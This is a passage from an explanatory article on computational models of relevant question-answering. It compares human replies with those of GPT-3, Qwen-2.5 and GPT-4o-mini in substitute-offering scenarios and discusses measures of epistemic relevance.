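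Linglib, an online library of formal models of language, includes a simplified version with β and the cost per drink both set at 0.96. With natural logarithms for informativeness, it gives these scores:

| Reply | Informativeness | Value to the customer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "no" | −2.08 | 3.40 | 3.18 |
| No, but there is iced coffee | −1.39 | 5.56 | 4.32 |
| No, but there is soda | −1.39 | 4.24 | 3.05 |
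| No, but there is Chardonnay | −1.39 | 3.31 | 2.17 |
| No, but there are all three | 0 | 7.13 | 3.97 |

The model scores individual replies by how good the customer thinks her prospects are after hearing them. Benz showed that this criterion can reward misleading remarks. The informativeness term offers some protection because it depends on what the barista knows, but a β of 0.96 gives it little weight.

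The best-fitting β was 0.96 for situations like this one but only 0.29 in another study, where the same question came up in two different contexts. *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions* (Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins) gives an example in which a friend asks for a blanket and the person answering can offer bubble wrap, a pillow, a sleeping bag or a carpet. The sleeping bag is best if the friend is having guests to stay, but the bubble wrap is best if she has to pack a mirror.

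Even with a β as low as 0.29, value to the asker determines which item people name, because naming any one item is equally informative and takes the same effort. The size of β has more influence on how much they say. A low β therefore doesn't mean that people mostly ignored the asker's purpose. The value of β is also hard to interpret because informativeness and value to the asker are in different units.

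### People and models as answerers

In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023), Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues asked 162 people to write replies in situations like the one in the café. About 52% of replies named only the best substitute, 20% offered nothing, 18% named a similar item and 10% listed everything. Almost nobody offered the Chardonnay. The full version of Hawkins and colleagues' model predicted 62% for the best substitute, 22% for offering nothing and 14% for a similar item, but under 1% for listing everything.

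The same researchers gave 130 other people questions like the one about the blanket, and compared their replies with those of GPT-3, a model from that period. They also tried giving GPT-3 a sample reply with an explanation of why it was relevant:

| What the reply offered | People (%) | GPT-3 (%) | GPT-3 with an explained example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the item best for the purpose | 33 | 6 | 45 |
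| Only the item most like the one requested | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| Another item or mix of related items | 33 | 31 | 22 |
| An unrelated item | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Everything | 3 | 42 | 9 |
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Something else | 13 | 12 | 4 |

Without an example, GPT-3 often listed everything, which is informative but leaves the asker to work out what is useful. Its replies were much more selective when it was given an example with an explanation. These figures come from an early model and are not a guide to current ones.

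Newer small models also matched people's replies poorly. Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025), in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, tried three sizes of Qwen-2.5 with four prompts each and measured how far each mix of replies was from people's. Only one of the twelve combinations came as close as assuming that all five kinds of reply were equally common. GPT-4o-mini came closer to people when it worked through the steps of Hawkins and colleagues' model separately than when it followed similar reasoning in a single prompt.

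GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how happy someone would be with a substitute correlated at 0.92 with people's ratings. It was less reliable at judging whether a reply that mentioned other items was true in the situation, and versions that relied on it for this produced too many unrelated offers. Mistakes about which items are available may do more harm in this kind of agent than mistakes about what the customer would like.

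People's judgments of relevance don't depend only on usefulness for a choice. In *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance*, Warstadt, Agha and Franke (2026) asked people how likely a "yes" answer to a question was before and after a reply, how sure they were of each estimate, and how relevant the reply was. The Bayes factor, whose logarithm is the weight of evidence, predicted relevance ratings better than entropy reduction or divergence did. Predictions improved when Warstadt and colleagues also accounted for how sure people were of their probabilities. For example, a large sample of apples from a barrel can leave someone's estimate of the share of red ones unchanged but make them much surer of it. An agent that stores only one probability for each possibility would treat such a sample as irrelevant.

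But changes in belief didn't explain all the ratings. Some people called a reply relevant although it hadn't changed their own beliefs, perhaps because they were thinking of what somebody else would learn from it. A reply can also be useful without answering the question. If someone asks whether a wedding will be outdoors, "I will be close by with an umbrella" gives little information about the venue but may settle the worry behind the question.

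The speaker has to guess why she asked in order to give such a reply, and language models seem to suggest a narrower range of reasons than people do. When Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke asked 35 people to suggest goals behind a question, the suggestions often involved other people, such as getting something for a friend. GPT-4o-mini's suggestions stayed closer to the requested item. REVOIR could have the same difficulty when choosing what to ask, because it simulates replies only for the five meanings the model has generated. If the drink is for a friend and none of the five meanings includes that possibility, asking who it is for will seem pointless.
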